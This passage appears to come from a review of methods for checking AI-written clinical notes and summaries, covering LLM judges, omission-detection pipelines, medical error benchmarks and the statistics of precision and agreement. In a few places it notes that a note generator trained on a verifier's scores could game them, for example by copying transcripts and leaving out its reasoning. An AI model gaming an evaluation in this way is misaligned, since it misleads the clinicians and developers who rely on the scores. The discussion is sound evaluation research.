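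Accepting reasonable inferences also requires a judge that can recognize them. *CLExEval* (2026) measured how often four fairly small models approved clinical answers known to be wrong. GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of faulty reasoning. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model specialized for medicine, approved every failure on almost every measure. Current large models would probably do better, but medical training alone evidently doesn't make a model a reliable judge. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), describes judges that confused long-standing diagnoses with newly inferred ones and overstated the performance of the models they graded.

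### The case for accepting inference

The main argument for an inference-aware verifier is that clinical notes are supposed to contain interpretation. "Breathless when climbing stairs" becomes "dyspnea on exertion", and a patient with a penicillin allergy needs a treatment plan without penicillin. A verifier that flags such inferences wastes the clinician's time and may make a flag about a wrong dose easier to miss.

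Literal checking can also make the notes worse. If developers use its verdicts to train or select a generator, the generator can improve its score by copying the patient's words and leaving out the reasoning. Vachhani and colleagues warn that such notes could be faithful to the transcript and still clinically incomplete. They don't test this, but it is a plausible result of rewarding a model for avoiding flags.

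Official guidance doesn't settle how strict the standard should be. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of guidance on AI scribes, found that the documents agree that clinicians should verify the notes but differ on what verification means and what kinds of error it should detect.

### Different rules for different claims

A verifier can apply different standards to different parts of a note. It can accept synonyms everywhere but require direct evidence for doses, test results, examinations and anything the note records as already done. In the assessment, it could accept a diagnosis that the doctor stated in other words and flag any that the generator inferred. It should also flag inferred treatments in the plan, because a treatment can be standard for a condition without being what this doctor decided to do.

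Jang and colleagues used a scoring method that could help with the inferred claims. They checked the models' explanations against the patient's documents and, separately, against medical references. The document check labels each claim as supported, contradicted or absent. In the reference check, if the first reference doesn't settle a claim, a second search covers about 347,000 passages from textbooks and a clinical encyclopedia. They keep the results of the two checks separate, so a claim's medical plausibility can't make up for missing evidence about the patient.

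With this method, the verifier could mark the specialist referral in a note as "not in the consultation, but consistent with guidelines". The doctor could adopt the suggestion or delete it. Reviewing the flag would take extra time, but the doctor would know where the suggestion came from. The method still depends on the judge distinguishing a paraphrase from an inference, and neither Jang and colleagues nor Augnito tested how well it works on scribe notes.

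### What an error rate has to state

Studies define hallucinations differently, as *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on AI scribes, points out. A published rate is therefore hard to use unless the report gives its definition and the following details:

- **The unit.** The rate could be a share of claims, sentences or whole notes.
- **The complete instruction.** It should show how the reviewer treated inferences, unimportant errors and cases of doubt. The word "strict" isn't enough.
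- **The reviewer.** The report should name the model and version, or describe the people and their training.
- **The search.** Readers need to know how the reviewer found possible errors and which kinds it looked for. Fox and colleagues didn't search specifically for errors in drug terminology or for stigmatizing language, so their audit can't show that these are rare.
- **The severity threshold.** One company reported that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counted a missing item as a defect only if it was major or critical.
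- **The available source.** A scribe without access to the patient's record may invent a name that the record would have supplied, and a verifier without the record may flag a name that is correct.
- **The human checks.** Clinicians should review a sample of the rejected candidates as well as the upheld ones, since reviewing only upheld errors can't reveal what the reviewer excused.

Comparing AI-written notes with human-written notes under the same rules also helps. Fox and colleagues cite a company's evaluation that found hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. The 31% alone would give a poor idea of how much the AI had added to the usual level of error.

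Reporting the rate under two instructions would show how much it depends on the standard. The search and refuting review in the scribe audit cost about $530 in model fees, or less than a dollar per note, and the second instruction required only one more model call for each candidate in the sample. A hospital comparing two products could review both under the same two instructions and check whether the same product does better each time. In the scribe audit, the product with the highest share of upheld candidates under the refuting instruction did not have the highest share under the other instruction.

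## Detecting what a summary leaves out

A verifier that checks a summary claim by claim can't detect omissions, however strict its standard, because it checks only the claims that are there. Suppose the naproxen summary consisted only of "The team stopped naproxen." The record supports that claim, so the summary scores 100%. But the family doctor never learns that the patient's kidney function was falling, and might prescribe a similar drug.

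An LLM judge could in principle detect an omission by comparing the summary with the whole source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on consultation notes. They are the Composo team that ran the scribe audit. They cite three earlier audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

### Building notes with a known gap

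The test needs notes in which a particular fact is certainly missing. Public collections of mock consultations include clinicians' own notes, but these have too many gaps to serve as an answer key. When a model compared 98 of them with their transcripts, it found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind. Some of the notes were brief by design, so the 100% rate partly reflects a strict standard.

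The researchers therefore built their own key from the transcripts:

1. Claude Opus 5 listed the facts in each transcript, with a supporting quote for each.
2. Three more model calls checked the list for unsupported facts, trivia, and anything that hadn't come from the transcript.
3. A model repaired the clinician's note to agree with the list, which gave a "clean" note.
4. A model made a copy of the clean note with one error, and models from two companies checked the change.

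When the researchers tried the listing step on consultations they had written themselves, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts on their own lists.

The benchmark has 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it has an added or altered one. Facts were hard to delete because about a third of them appeared in more than one place, and 55 of 126 attempts at complete removal failed the check. The benchmark therefore records how much of each deleted fact remains in the note. The main tests used 495 pairs and 112 clean notes. Of the 293 deleted facts in those pairs, 150 left no trace, 86 left a fragment, and 57 were still fully stated elsewhere in the note.

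### How judges did on omissions

*Paired discrimination* measures how often a judge scores a flawed note lower than the matching note without the flaw. It is the share of pairs ranked correctly plus half the share of ties, so guessing gives 0.5. The best basic judge ranked 43% of the omission pairs correctly and tied on 41%, which gives about 0.63.

Fox and colleagues tested eight basic judge designs, all using GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. The designs combined three choices: whether the judge checked only for unsupported content or for missing content as well, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score out of 10, and whether it ran once or eight times. Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

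In practice, the judge must assess a single note without a complete version to compare it with. Under this condition, the best design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, which is hardly better than flagging notes at random. Two designs flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete notes.

This is likely because the judge can check a wrong dose against the transcript, but must identify an omitted fact without anything in the summary pointing to it. AbsenceBench, an earlier test outside medicine, found that models were much worse at spotting deletions than insertions, even when they had both the original and edited documents. Adding placeholders where text had been removed recovered much of the lost performance, but placing them in a clinical note would require already knowing what was missing.

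Changing the instructions helped only a little. The prompt for Composo's own commercial judge included a line stating that omissions are not errors, and deleting it didn't help. Telling the judge to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge also raised false alarms on 12.1% of clean notes.

People don't seem to have the same weakness. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the other errors. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

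### Turning one open question into many small ones

What worked better was to replace "Is anything missing?" with a list of questions such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" The researchers' pipeline does this in four steps:

1. **List.** A model extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note.
2. **Grade.** A second model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
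3. **Check.** A third model marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent in the note. Facts marked absent get a second look.
4. **Decide.** The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The rule about critical facts caught more omissions than a rule that flags notes in which too small a share of the facts is present. On a subset of 131 notes with omissions, the first caught 20.6% and the second caught 7.6%, with the same verdicts and the same 2.1% rate of false alarms. One missing fact out of 38 barely changes the share of facts present, which averaged 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission.

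Judging each fact separately also helps more than providing the list. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which judged each fact separately, reached 0.79.

The other successful method uses a single prompt. The researchers produced it with GEPA, a program that repeatedly revises a prompt based on its failures. One of the resulting prompts told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. The judge did poorly with reasoning turned off, probably because it couldn't work through those steps before answering. With reasoning on, it gave most clean notes a perfect 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower.

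| Method | Paired discrimination, added or altered content | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best basic judge, GPT-5.4 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Basic judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.961 | 0.683 | 19.9% | 2.1% |
| Pipeline | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Optimized prompt | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The optimized prompt caught significantly more omissions than the pipeline, including 58.9% of the critical ones, compared with the pipeline's 39.7%. But it flags a note only by scoring it below 10, so the clinician has to reread the note against the transcript to find what is missing. The pipeline names the missing fact, which takes seconds to check. The pipeline costs 45 cents per note. One run of the prompt costs about five cents, but its detection rate comes from a majority vote over three runs, which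 would cost about 14 cents.

The pipeline is poor at detecting added or altered content, because a summary can include an invented fact without omitting a real one. It would have to run alongside a claim-by-claim verifier.

The Gemini row weakens the case for a pipeline, because asking Gemini for a score without giving it a list of facts came fairly close to the pipeline's result. When Gemini also did the checking inside the pipeline, the pipeline caught 22.1% of the omissions in the smaller subset, and the basic Gemini judge caught 16.5%. Both raised false alarms on 2.1% of clean notes. The near-chance results on single notes therefore apply to GPT-5.4 without reasoning, not to every LLM judge. Gemini was also far better at spotting additions than omissions, however.

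The test may also favor the pipeline because Claude Opus 5 wrote both the answer key and the pipeline's list of facts. Fox and colleagues answer that a cruder checker, which used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, ranked the pairs about as well. A physician also reviewed ten cases where the pipeline and the best basic judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline in all ten, but that physician is an author of the study.

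### When the fact appears somewhere else

Both methods usually miss an omission when the note mentions the fact elsewhere. Suppose a doctor presses under the patient's ribs and finds the tenderness typical of an inflamed gallbladder. The examination section leaves this out, but the assessment mentions it as a reason for suspecting gallbladder disease. A checker that looks for the finding anywhere in the note will find it in the assessment, so it won't flag the omission. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the optimized prompt flagged four.

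It's debatable whether these notes should count as flawed. The information is still there, and in 37 of the 61 such pairs in the full benchmark it was in the assessment or plan, which most readers will look at. Excluding these notes raises detection to 30.5% for the pipeline and 44.1% for the prompt. But in 55 of the 61 pairs, the surviving mention was under a different heading from the deleted one. That could be dangerous for an allergy, since a doctor in a hurry may read only the allergy list. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this approach.

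### Results on real scribe notes

The researchers also ran the methods on 261 notes from their scribe audit. The audit's panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and had not confirmed any errors in the other 174.

| Method | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Notes with no confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best basic judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
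| Optimized prompt, same threshold | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Optimized prompt, lower threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% |

On real notes, with their original thresholds, the pipeline and the optimized prompt flagged about twice the share of flawed notes that they had on the benchmark, but their false-alarm rates rose seven- to eightfold. The basic judge's detection rate more than tripled, and its false alarms rose by half. A model had repaired the benchmark's clean notes to match the list of facts, so they were unusually complete, while real notes leave out many things. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 facts missing from each real note and 1.1 from each benchmark note.

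Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the panel excused because it was instructed to refute them, so the true false-alarm rates are probably lower than the table shows. The results in the last row are probably optimistic because the researchers chose the lower threshold using the same notes they tested it on. A hospital would have to set the threshold using its own notes.

A flag is also more useful if it points to the right omission. The pipeline named a fact that matched the confirmed omission in 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, based on a rough comparison of wording. Those 34 notes are about 39% of the 87 notes.

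### Who decides which facts matter

Every method of this kind needs some way to separate important facts from trivia. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, introduced the approach of listing facts and checking for each one, and they judged importance by diagnosis. GPT-4 read a consultation, listed up to ten possible diagnoses, and graded how much each fact mattered to them. The score for a note, where higher is worse, is

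score = sum over omitted facts of max(importance, uniqueness)

Importance is 1 for a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for anything else. Uniqueness is 1 ÷ n, where n is the number of facts that point to the same underlying process for a given diagnosis. The only clue to a rare disease therefore counts as 1 even if it looks trivial.

In one example, a note about a tired, dizzy woman left out five facts, which a model scored for importance. Her low hemoglobin scored 1 and her slightly reduced heart function 0.5. A trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathing trouble scored 0.1 each, bringing the total to 1.8. The trip would matter a lot if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks spread in that region. But the model would still give the trip a low score if it didn't identify Lyme disease as a possible diagnosis.

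Three doctors agreed with 80% of the model's verdicts on whether a fact was missing and with 89.3% of its importance grades. The grades were already filled in when the doctors saw them, which probably raised the 89.3% figure.

Fox and colleagues instead used written rules that count a fact as critical if getting it wrong could plausibly change what a clinician does or create a safety risk. Two models grading the same items without the rules barely agreed (Cohen's kappa of 0.18). Kappa was 0.66 for two models that used the rules, but these were different models grading different items. Clear rules also don't guarantee good grades. A physician coauthor reviewed ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's rule and at first called only one critical. After seeing more context, the physician called six critical and considered all ten clinically relevant.

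*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that learns from clinicians' past summaries. For 5,000 hospital admissions, GPT-5-mini marked which sentences in the notes had content that appeared in the clinician's final summary. A small model then learned to predict these choices. For a new admission, this model picks the 100 sentences a clinician would most likely include, and a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one. The check costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

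Two clinicians reviewed the system's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. They also reviewed ten from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini judged importance directly.

| Who chose the important facts | Confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on past summaries | 56.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.2% | 6.8% |

Past summaries were clearly the better guide. But the clinicians agreed on only half of the omissions in the trained model's list that at least one of them confirmed, so there may be no single correct list for a checker to match. The study also didn't measure how many omissions the system missed, which would have required the clinicians to read the complete records. A model trained on past summaries also learns clinicians' habits, including the bad ones. If doctors at a hospital rarely write down why they stopped a drug, the system will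 learn to treat the reason as unimportant.

### Answers that have no transcript

An answer to a patient's question is harder to check for omissions than a summary because no transcript or record contains everything the answer should include. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models (Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 mini) judge the completeness of chatbot answers. They used 540 answers that clinicians had reviewed for dangerous omissions and 1,281 from HealthBench, a collection with checklists written by clinicians.

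The judges performed close to chance. Their AUC, the probability that a judge rates a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Even with the judges' ratings, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often disagreed about what was missing. They cited the same omission only 24.6% of the time and entirely different ones 30.2% of the time. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5 mini did the comparison. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge listed advice on when to stop exercising and a mention of preeclampsia. The judge's points are sensible, but an answer rewritten to include them would still lack the clinician's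 warning.

When the models wrote their own checklists for the 540 answers, they detected omissions about as well as chance (AUC 0.50 or 0.51). The clinicians' checklists on HealthBench gave 0.85 to 0.93, but DeLucia and colleagues set these results aside because the same checklists had determined which answers counted as complete. The judges were weaker than the best current models, which may explain part of the failure. But a checklist for an open question depends on the model knowing what a clinician would want, because there is no transcript to take the items from.

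### Whether a concise summary loses out

Schumacher and colleagues state that a good summary should omit irrelevant information, but their method is strict about the facts it checks. If the patient reports severe pain and the note records only pain, the method counts the fact as omitted.

An omission checker can easily become too strict when it looks for more than critical facts. In the Composo benchmark, when the pipeline's rule covered supporting facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the clean ones. The cruder checker, which looked for about 62 ungraded facts in each note, flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark measures whether facts from the transcript appear in the note, which is a stricter standard than good documentation.

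An omission check will flag concise notes more often than long ones, and some of those flags will be unfair. If developers chose a generator by its omission score alone, they would favor one that copied everything into the note. A claim-by-claim score has the opposite bias and favors generators that write less. Using both scores limits each kind of gaming, but neither penalizes a note for being too long to read.

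A hospital could reduce the unfair flags by having its clinicians decide in advance what each type of note must contain. The list for a discharge summary would likely include allergies, changes to medicines and warnings about when to seek help. The checker could then flag any missing item on that list and show other absent facts only as suggestions.

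## How verifiers are tested, and what their scores mean

Whoever tests a verifier chooses the texts, the errors they contain, the people who label the texts, the threshold for flagging and the score to publish. Each choice can make the same verifier look much better or worse.

### Planted and natural errors

Natural errors are slow to collect. Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of sentences in AI scribe notes were unsupported. At that rate, someone would have to check about 6,800 sentences to find 100 errors. Many researchers therefore plant errors, so they can have as many as they want and already know where they are.

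In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) built one dataset of each kind from a public collection of consultation transcripts and notes. For the planted errors, they changed the transcripts and left the notes alone. Claude Sonnet 3.5 split each note into atomic facts, selected some, and rewrote the transcript to remove every mention of them. For example, if a note lists knee pain and the rewritten transcript no longer mentions it, that part of the note is unsupported. Medical scribes checked the 570 altered transcripts and corrected 428 lines, an average of less than one per transcript.

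The natural errors came from summaries that four models wrote of the consultations. Clinical scribes labeled each statement, and the researchers counted hallucinations, misunderstandings and unstated inferences as errors.

They then measured the correlation between each method's output and the number of errors in a text, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors |
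|---|---|---|
| FENICE, an existing checker for summaries | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| AlignScore, an entailment-based checker | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| One prompt asking Claude to count the errors | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Claude lists the facts in both texts, then compares the lists | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude lists the facts, and a small model compares them by similarity | 0.42 | 0.37 |

FENICE did best on the planted errors, but on the natural ones it did worse than BERTScore (0.16), a general measure of how similar two texts are. This is probably because deleting every mention of a fact leaves an obvious gap, while a natural error is often a misreading of something the patient did say.

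The methods that compare lists of facts did much better, even though the researchers had developed them on planted errors. So planted errors can help in building a verifier, as long as someone then tests it on natural ones. But a correlation of 0.36 is still weak, accounting for only about 13% of the variation in error counts. It also doesn't measure sensitivity, because a method can count roughly the right number of errors while flagging the wrong claims.

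Datasets with natural errors tend to be small. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts labeled 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by models. *MedHal* (2025) used some of these model-written summaries, the natural errors from BN and colleagues, and planted errors from the MEDEC benchmark.

### What MEDEC and MedHallu can show

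MEDEC contains 3,848 clinical texts, according to *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026). Each text is either correct or has one error in the diagnosis, management, treatment, drug therapy or organism causing the illness. In one part of the collection, medical students wrote the errors by hand. A model has to decide whether each text contains an error and, if so, find the sentence containing it and correct the error.

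The model doesn't get a patient record or transcript to compare the text with. If a note describes a tick bite followed by a spreading, ring-shaped rash, and then names the wrong bacterium, a model that knows what causes Lyme disease can find the error. But MEDEC couldn't test for the wrong date in the naproxen summary, because nothing in that summary shows that the date is wrong. A high score is therefore better evidence of medical knowledge than of the ability to check a note against its source.

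Another weakness, as *MEDIC* (2024) points out, is the limit of one error per text, since a real note can contain several. *MEDIC* also scores corrections by their similarity to a reference answer, so a correct fix in different words can lose points. *MedErrBench* (2026) adds that research on medical error correction relies heavily on MEDEC, which covers only one language and few types of error. *MedErrBench* has 2,506 texts in English, Chinese and Arabic. *MedGuards* (2026), which describes a system of several cooperating models, uses both benchmarks.

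*MEDEC* (2024) reported that the best models did well at finding errors in medical notes, but doctors did better. That comparison is now two years old. Warner and colleagues have since tested 61 models on a suite of 30 benchmarks that includes MEDEC, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were among the leaders. The suite also covers exam questions, medical calculations and much else, so a model's overall rank is weak evidence of how well it finds errors in notes.

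*MedHallu* (2025) tests checkers on 10,000 pairs of medical questions and answers based on PubMedQA, a collection of questions about biomedical research. An automated pipeline generated the wrong answers. On the hardest group, the best model reached an F1 of 0.625. A checker that flags every answer would get an F1 of 0.67 on a test where half the answers are wrong, because it would have 50% precision and 100% sensitivity. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so newer ones would probably do better.

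The wrong answers in *MedHallu* that models most often missed were close in meaning to the correct ones. This makes the dataset useful for testing whether a verifier catches subtle errors, such as the slightly wrong thresholds that got through in the cardiology audit. It can't show how often a verifier would raise false alarms on real answers, because the errors in the dataset are planted and far more common than in practice.

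Giving the models relevant medical knowledge and letting them answer "not sure" improved precision and F1 by up to 38%. A "not sure" option can raise a score just by letting the model skip difficult cases, so the results should include how often the model used it and what would happen to those claims in practice.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A verifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity sounds good. Suppose it checks 10,000 sentences, of which 1.47% are unsupported.

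| | Unsupported sentences | Correct sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier flags | 132 | 493 (false alarms) | 625 |
| Verifier accepts | 15 (misses) | 9,360 | 9,375 |
| Total | 147 | 9,853 | 10,000 |

Only 132 of the 625 flags are right, so precision is 21%. The general formula is

precision = p × sensitivity ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

where p is the share of sentences that are unsupported. In a test set where half the sentences are unsupported, the same verifier would have a precision of 95%. A developer could truthfully publish that figure, and a hospital would then find that four out of five flags were false alarms.

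The notes in the Asgari study averaged about 29 sentences. At that length, a clinician would see nearly ten flags for every five notes, but only about two real errors. After a few weeks, many clinicians would probably stop reading the flags carefully.

Even if the verifier had perfect sensitivity and caught all 147 errors, its precision would rise only to 23%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would increase precision to 57%, because false alarms come from the correct sentences, which far outnumber the errors. For a verifier that interrupts clinicians, a few points of specificity can therefore matter more than a large gain in sensitivity.

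### A test on real peer reviews

Reviewers who assess papers for scientific conferences sometimes misstate what a paper contains. One wrote that a study used the language model Phi-3 when it had used Phi-2. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reviews from one machine-learning conference to train verifiers to find such mistakes.

They then tested the verifiers on 1,161 real reviews from another conference. Without seeing any verifier's output, two experts had compared these reviews with the papers and found 20 (1.7%) that made this kind of mistake.

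| Verifier | Reviews flagged | Real errors caught, of 20 | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 17 | 0.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 272 | 20 | 22.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 356 | 19 | 29.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 396 | 20 | 33.0% | 5% |

On planted errors from the second conference, the trained Qwen model had a precision of 87%. Judging by its scores, about half of those reviews contained an error, and it wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest. With the same false-alarm rate on real reviews, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct. Its precision therefore fell to 7% on real reviews mostly because real errors are rarer, although it also raised false alarms more often.

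In a separate check, experts read 200 consecutive flags on real reviews and confirmed only 11. Some false alarms occurred because the reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

Claude's result is much more encouraging because it shows that a verifier can avoid low precision even when errors are rare, if it almost never rejects correct text. But with only 20 errors, the sensitivities are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 97% for Claude and 83% to 100% for the trained Qwen model, so a difference of three reviews doesn't prove that Qwen catches more errors.

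Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained model as a first screen, then having a person or a stronger model read the 272 reviews it flagged. A person might then find all 20 errors after reading less than a quarter of all the reviews. If Claude did the second check, it would probably miss the same three errors as before, and the first screen would mainly save money.

### High agreement can hide missed errors

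Many studies report how often a verifier agrees with clinicians. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, show the problem with this measure using a constructed example. A judge checks whether each of 100 notes preserved an instruction about emergency care. Clinicians consider five notes unsafe.

Clinicians label five of 100 notes unsafe. Judge A accepts every note, so it misses all five. Judge B flags all five, along with five safe notes. Both judges agree with the clinicians on 95 notes, even though A is useless and B would be quite helpful.

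Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both use the formula from the VeriFact calculation, (A − E) ÷ (1 − E), but they define E, the agreement expected by chance, differently. For kappa, E is the probability that the judge and the clinicians would agree if each gave verdicts at random, at their own usual rates. Judge A always answers "safe" and the clinicians do so 95% of the time, so actual agreement and E are both 0.95, and kappa is 0. Judge B answers "safe" 90% of the time, so E is (0.10 × 0.05) + (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.86, and kappa is 0.64.

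For AC1, E is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the share of notes the judge marked unsafe and the share the clinicians marked unsafe. AC1 is 0.95 for judge A and 0.94 for judge B, so the judge that misses every unsafe note scores slightly higher.

Kappa does better in this example, but it also has a weakness. The next table shows both measures for the verifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

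| Share of sentences that are unsupported | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 95% |
| 1.47% | 94.9% | 0.33 | 0.95 | 21% |

When errors become rare, kappa drops sharply and AC1 rises, even if the verifier judges each sentence as well as before. Readers therefore can't conclude that a verifier is bad from a kappa of 0.33 or good from an AC1 of 0.95. Neither score shows how many errors the verifier missed, so readers also need to know how many supported and unsupported claims it flagged and how many of each it accepted.

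The problem also occurs with real judges. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a pediatric decision-support system in which language models agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When the models had to give a pass or fail instead, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

Averages can mislead in the same way. *CareTransition-Audit* (2026) compared 11 models with a clinician on 46 questions about what discharge summaries contained. The closest model's average completeness score was only 4.8 percentage points below the clinician's. But agreement with the clinician was below a kappa of 0.6 for every model, so even a model with a similar average could disagree about which items were missing.

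### When clinicians disagree about a flag

All these measures depend on the clinicians' labels being right. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI auditor flagged possible problems and three academic urologists judged which flags were meaningful. The urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts, but their agreement was only "slight to fair", which usually means a kappa of no more than 0.40. The auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgment served as the reference.

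If one urologist accepts 60 of 100 flags and another accepts 30, the same tool has a precision of 60% or 30%, depending on who judges it. This audit compared the consultations with guidelines, which probably leaves more room for disagreement than checking whether a date in a summary matches the record. But the VeriFact clinicians, whose task was closer to simple fact-checking, also disagreed about many possible errors.

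Even slight carelessness can ruin the labels when errors are rare. Suppose one clinician labels the 10,000 sentences from the earlier calculation, catches all 147 errors, and wrongly marks 2% of the correct sentences as errors. The clinician's 344 "errors" then include 197 correct sentences. A perfect verifier would flag only the 147 real errors, so its sensitivity would appear to be 43%.

If three such clinicians voted and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 12 correct sentences would be on the list, and the perfect verifier's measured sensitivity would be 93%. Several labelers are therefore well worth using, although a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make. Yet Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges, 13 of which involved no human expert validation.

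A majority vote makes sense if the question has one right answer, such as whether a note includes an instruction to seek emergency care. But clinicians can disagree for good reasons about whether a note is complete enough. In such cases, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reporting the range of clinicians' judgments and showing where the verifier falls within it.

Four of the urology audit's five authors also co-wrote a policy paper, *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026). It calls for an "indeterminate" verdict when the information is insufficient, which seems sensible for verifiers too. If labelers have to choose between "supported" and "unsupported" when they can't tell, some of the reference labels will be guesses.

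### Thresholds on unfamiliar text

Many verifiers produce a number, such as a probability, and flag a claim if the number crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. The small model in the consultation study, for example, treats two facts as matching if their similarity is at least 0.75. BN and colleagues chose this value using a separate part of their data.

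The right threshold can change with the text. Two facts that mean the same thing may get a lower similarity score if a clinician uses unfamiliar abbreviations, so a threshold that worked on mock consultations could reject many correct claims in a busy clinic. The optimized prompt for finding omissions had this problem, with a false-alarm rate about seven times as high on real notes as on the benchmark.

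When errors are rare, a much smaller shift can greatly reduce precision. In the calculation above, precision falls from 57% to 21% if the verifier wrongly flags 5% of correct sentences instead of 1%.

A hospital should therefore choose the threshold on one batch of its own notes and test it on another. If clinicians have time to review one flag per note, the hospital can find the threshold that produces that many by counting flags, without labeling errors. It would still need labels to know how many errors the verifier misses at that threshold.

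### Many claims from a few documents

A test with thousands of claims can contain much less information than its size suggests if the claims come from only a few answers. *NPCBench* (2026), which tests models on the care of patients with a cancer of the upper throat, included an audit with 811 physician labels from only 48 model answers. After the researchers excluded 17 answers that had been cut short, 548 labels from 31 answers remained, or about 18 per answer.

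Labels from one answer tend to go together. If the judge misunderstands the case, it may get several of its verdicts on that answer wrong for the same reason. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent labels as

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r]

where n is the number of labels, m is the number per document, and r is how strongly labels from the same document resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If r were 0.2, the 548 labels would be worth about 126 independent ones, and a correct confidence interval would be about twice as wide as one that ignored the problem.

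A simple remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole documents. Researchers draw documents at random from their sample, allowing repeats, until they have as many as they started with, and then recalculate the score. They do this 1,000 times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. If several notes describe the same patient or consultation, they should draw patients or consultations instead.

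### A sound test, step by step

A hospital or developer could combine these precautions in five steps:

1. **Fix the verifier.** Settle the model version, prompt and threshold before the test, then run the verifier on randomly chosen documents of the kind it will check in practice. If the vendor later updates the underlying model, the results may no longer apply.
2. **Sample both groups.** Draw one random sample from the flagged claims and another from the accepted claims.
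3. **Label them blind.** Mix the two samples, hide the verifier's verdicts, and have at least two clinicians label each claim separately against the full source. Set the method for resolving disagreements in advance.
4. **Weight the results.** Scale each sample up to the size of the group it came from.
5. **Report both error rates.** Give the share of errors missed and the share of correct claims flagged, with confidence intervals and the underlying counts.

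Hiding the verifier's verdicts matters because people tend to follow a computer's suggestion. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Clinicians who see only flagged claims know the verifier's verdict even if nobody tells them.

To see why the weighting matters, suppose the verifier flags 625 of 10,000 sentences, as in the earlier example. Clinicians label 200 of the flagged sentences and find 42 real errors. They also label 600 of the 9,375 accepted sentences and find one. If the researchers pooled these labels without weighting them, they would conclude that the verifier had caught 42 of 43 errors, a sensitivity of 98%.

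But each labeled sentence in the flagged group represents about three sentences, while each one in the accepted group represents almost 16. The estimated totals are 131 errors caught and 16 missed, so sensitivity is 89%. Pooling the labels without weighting them also understates specificity, giving 79% instead of the weighted estimate of 95%.

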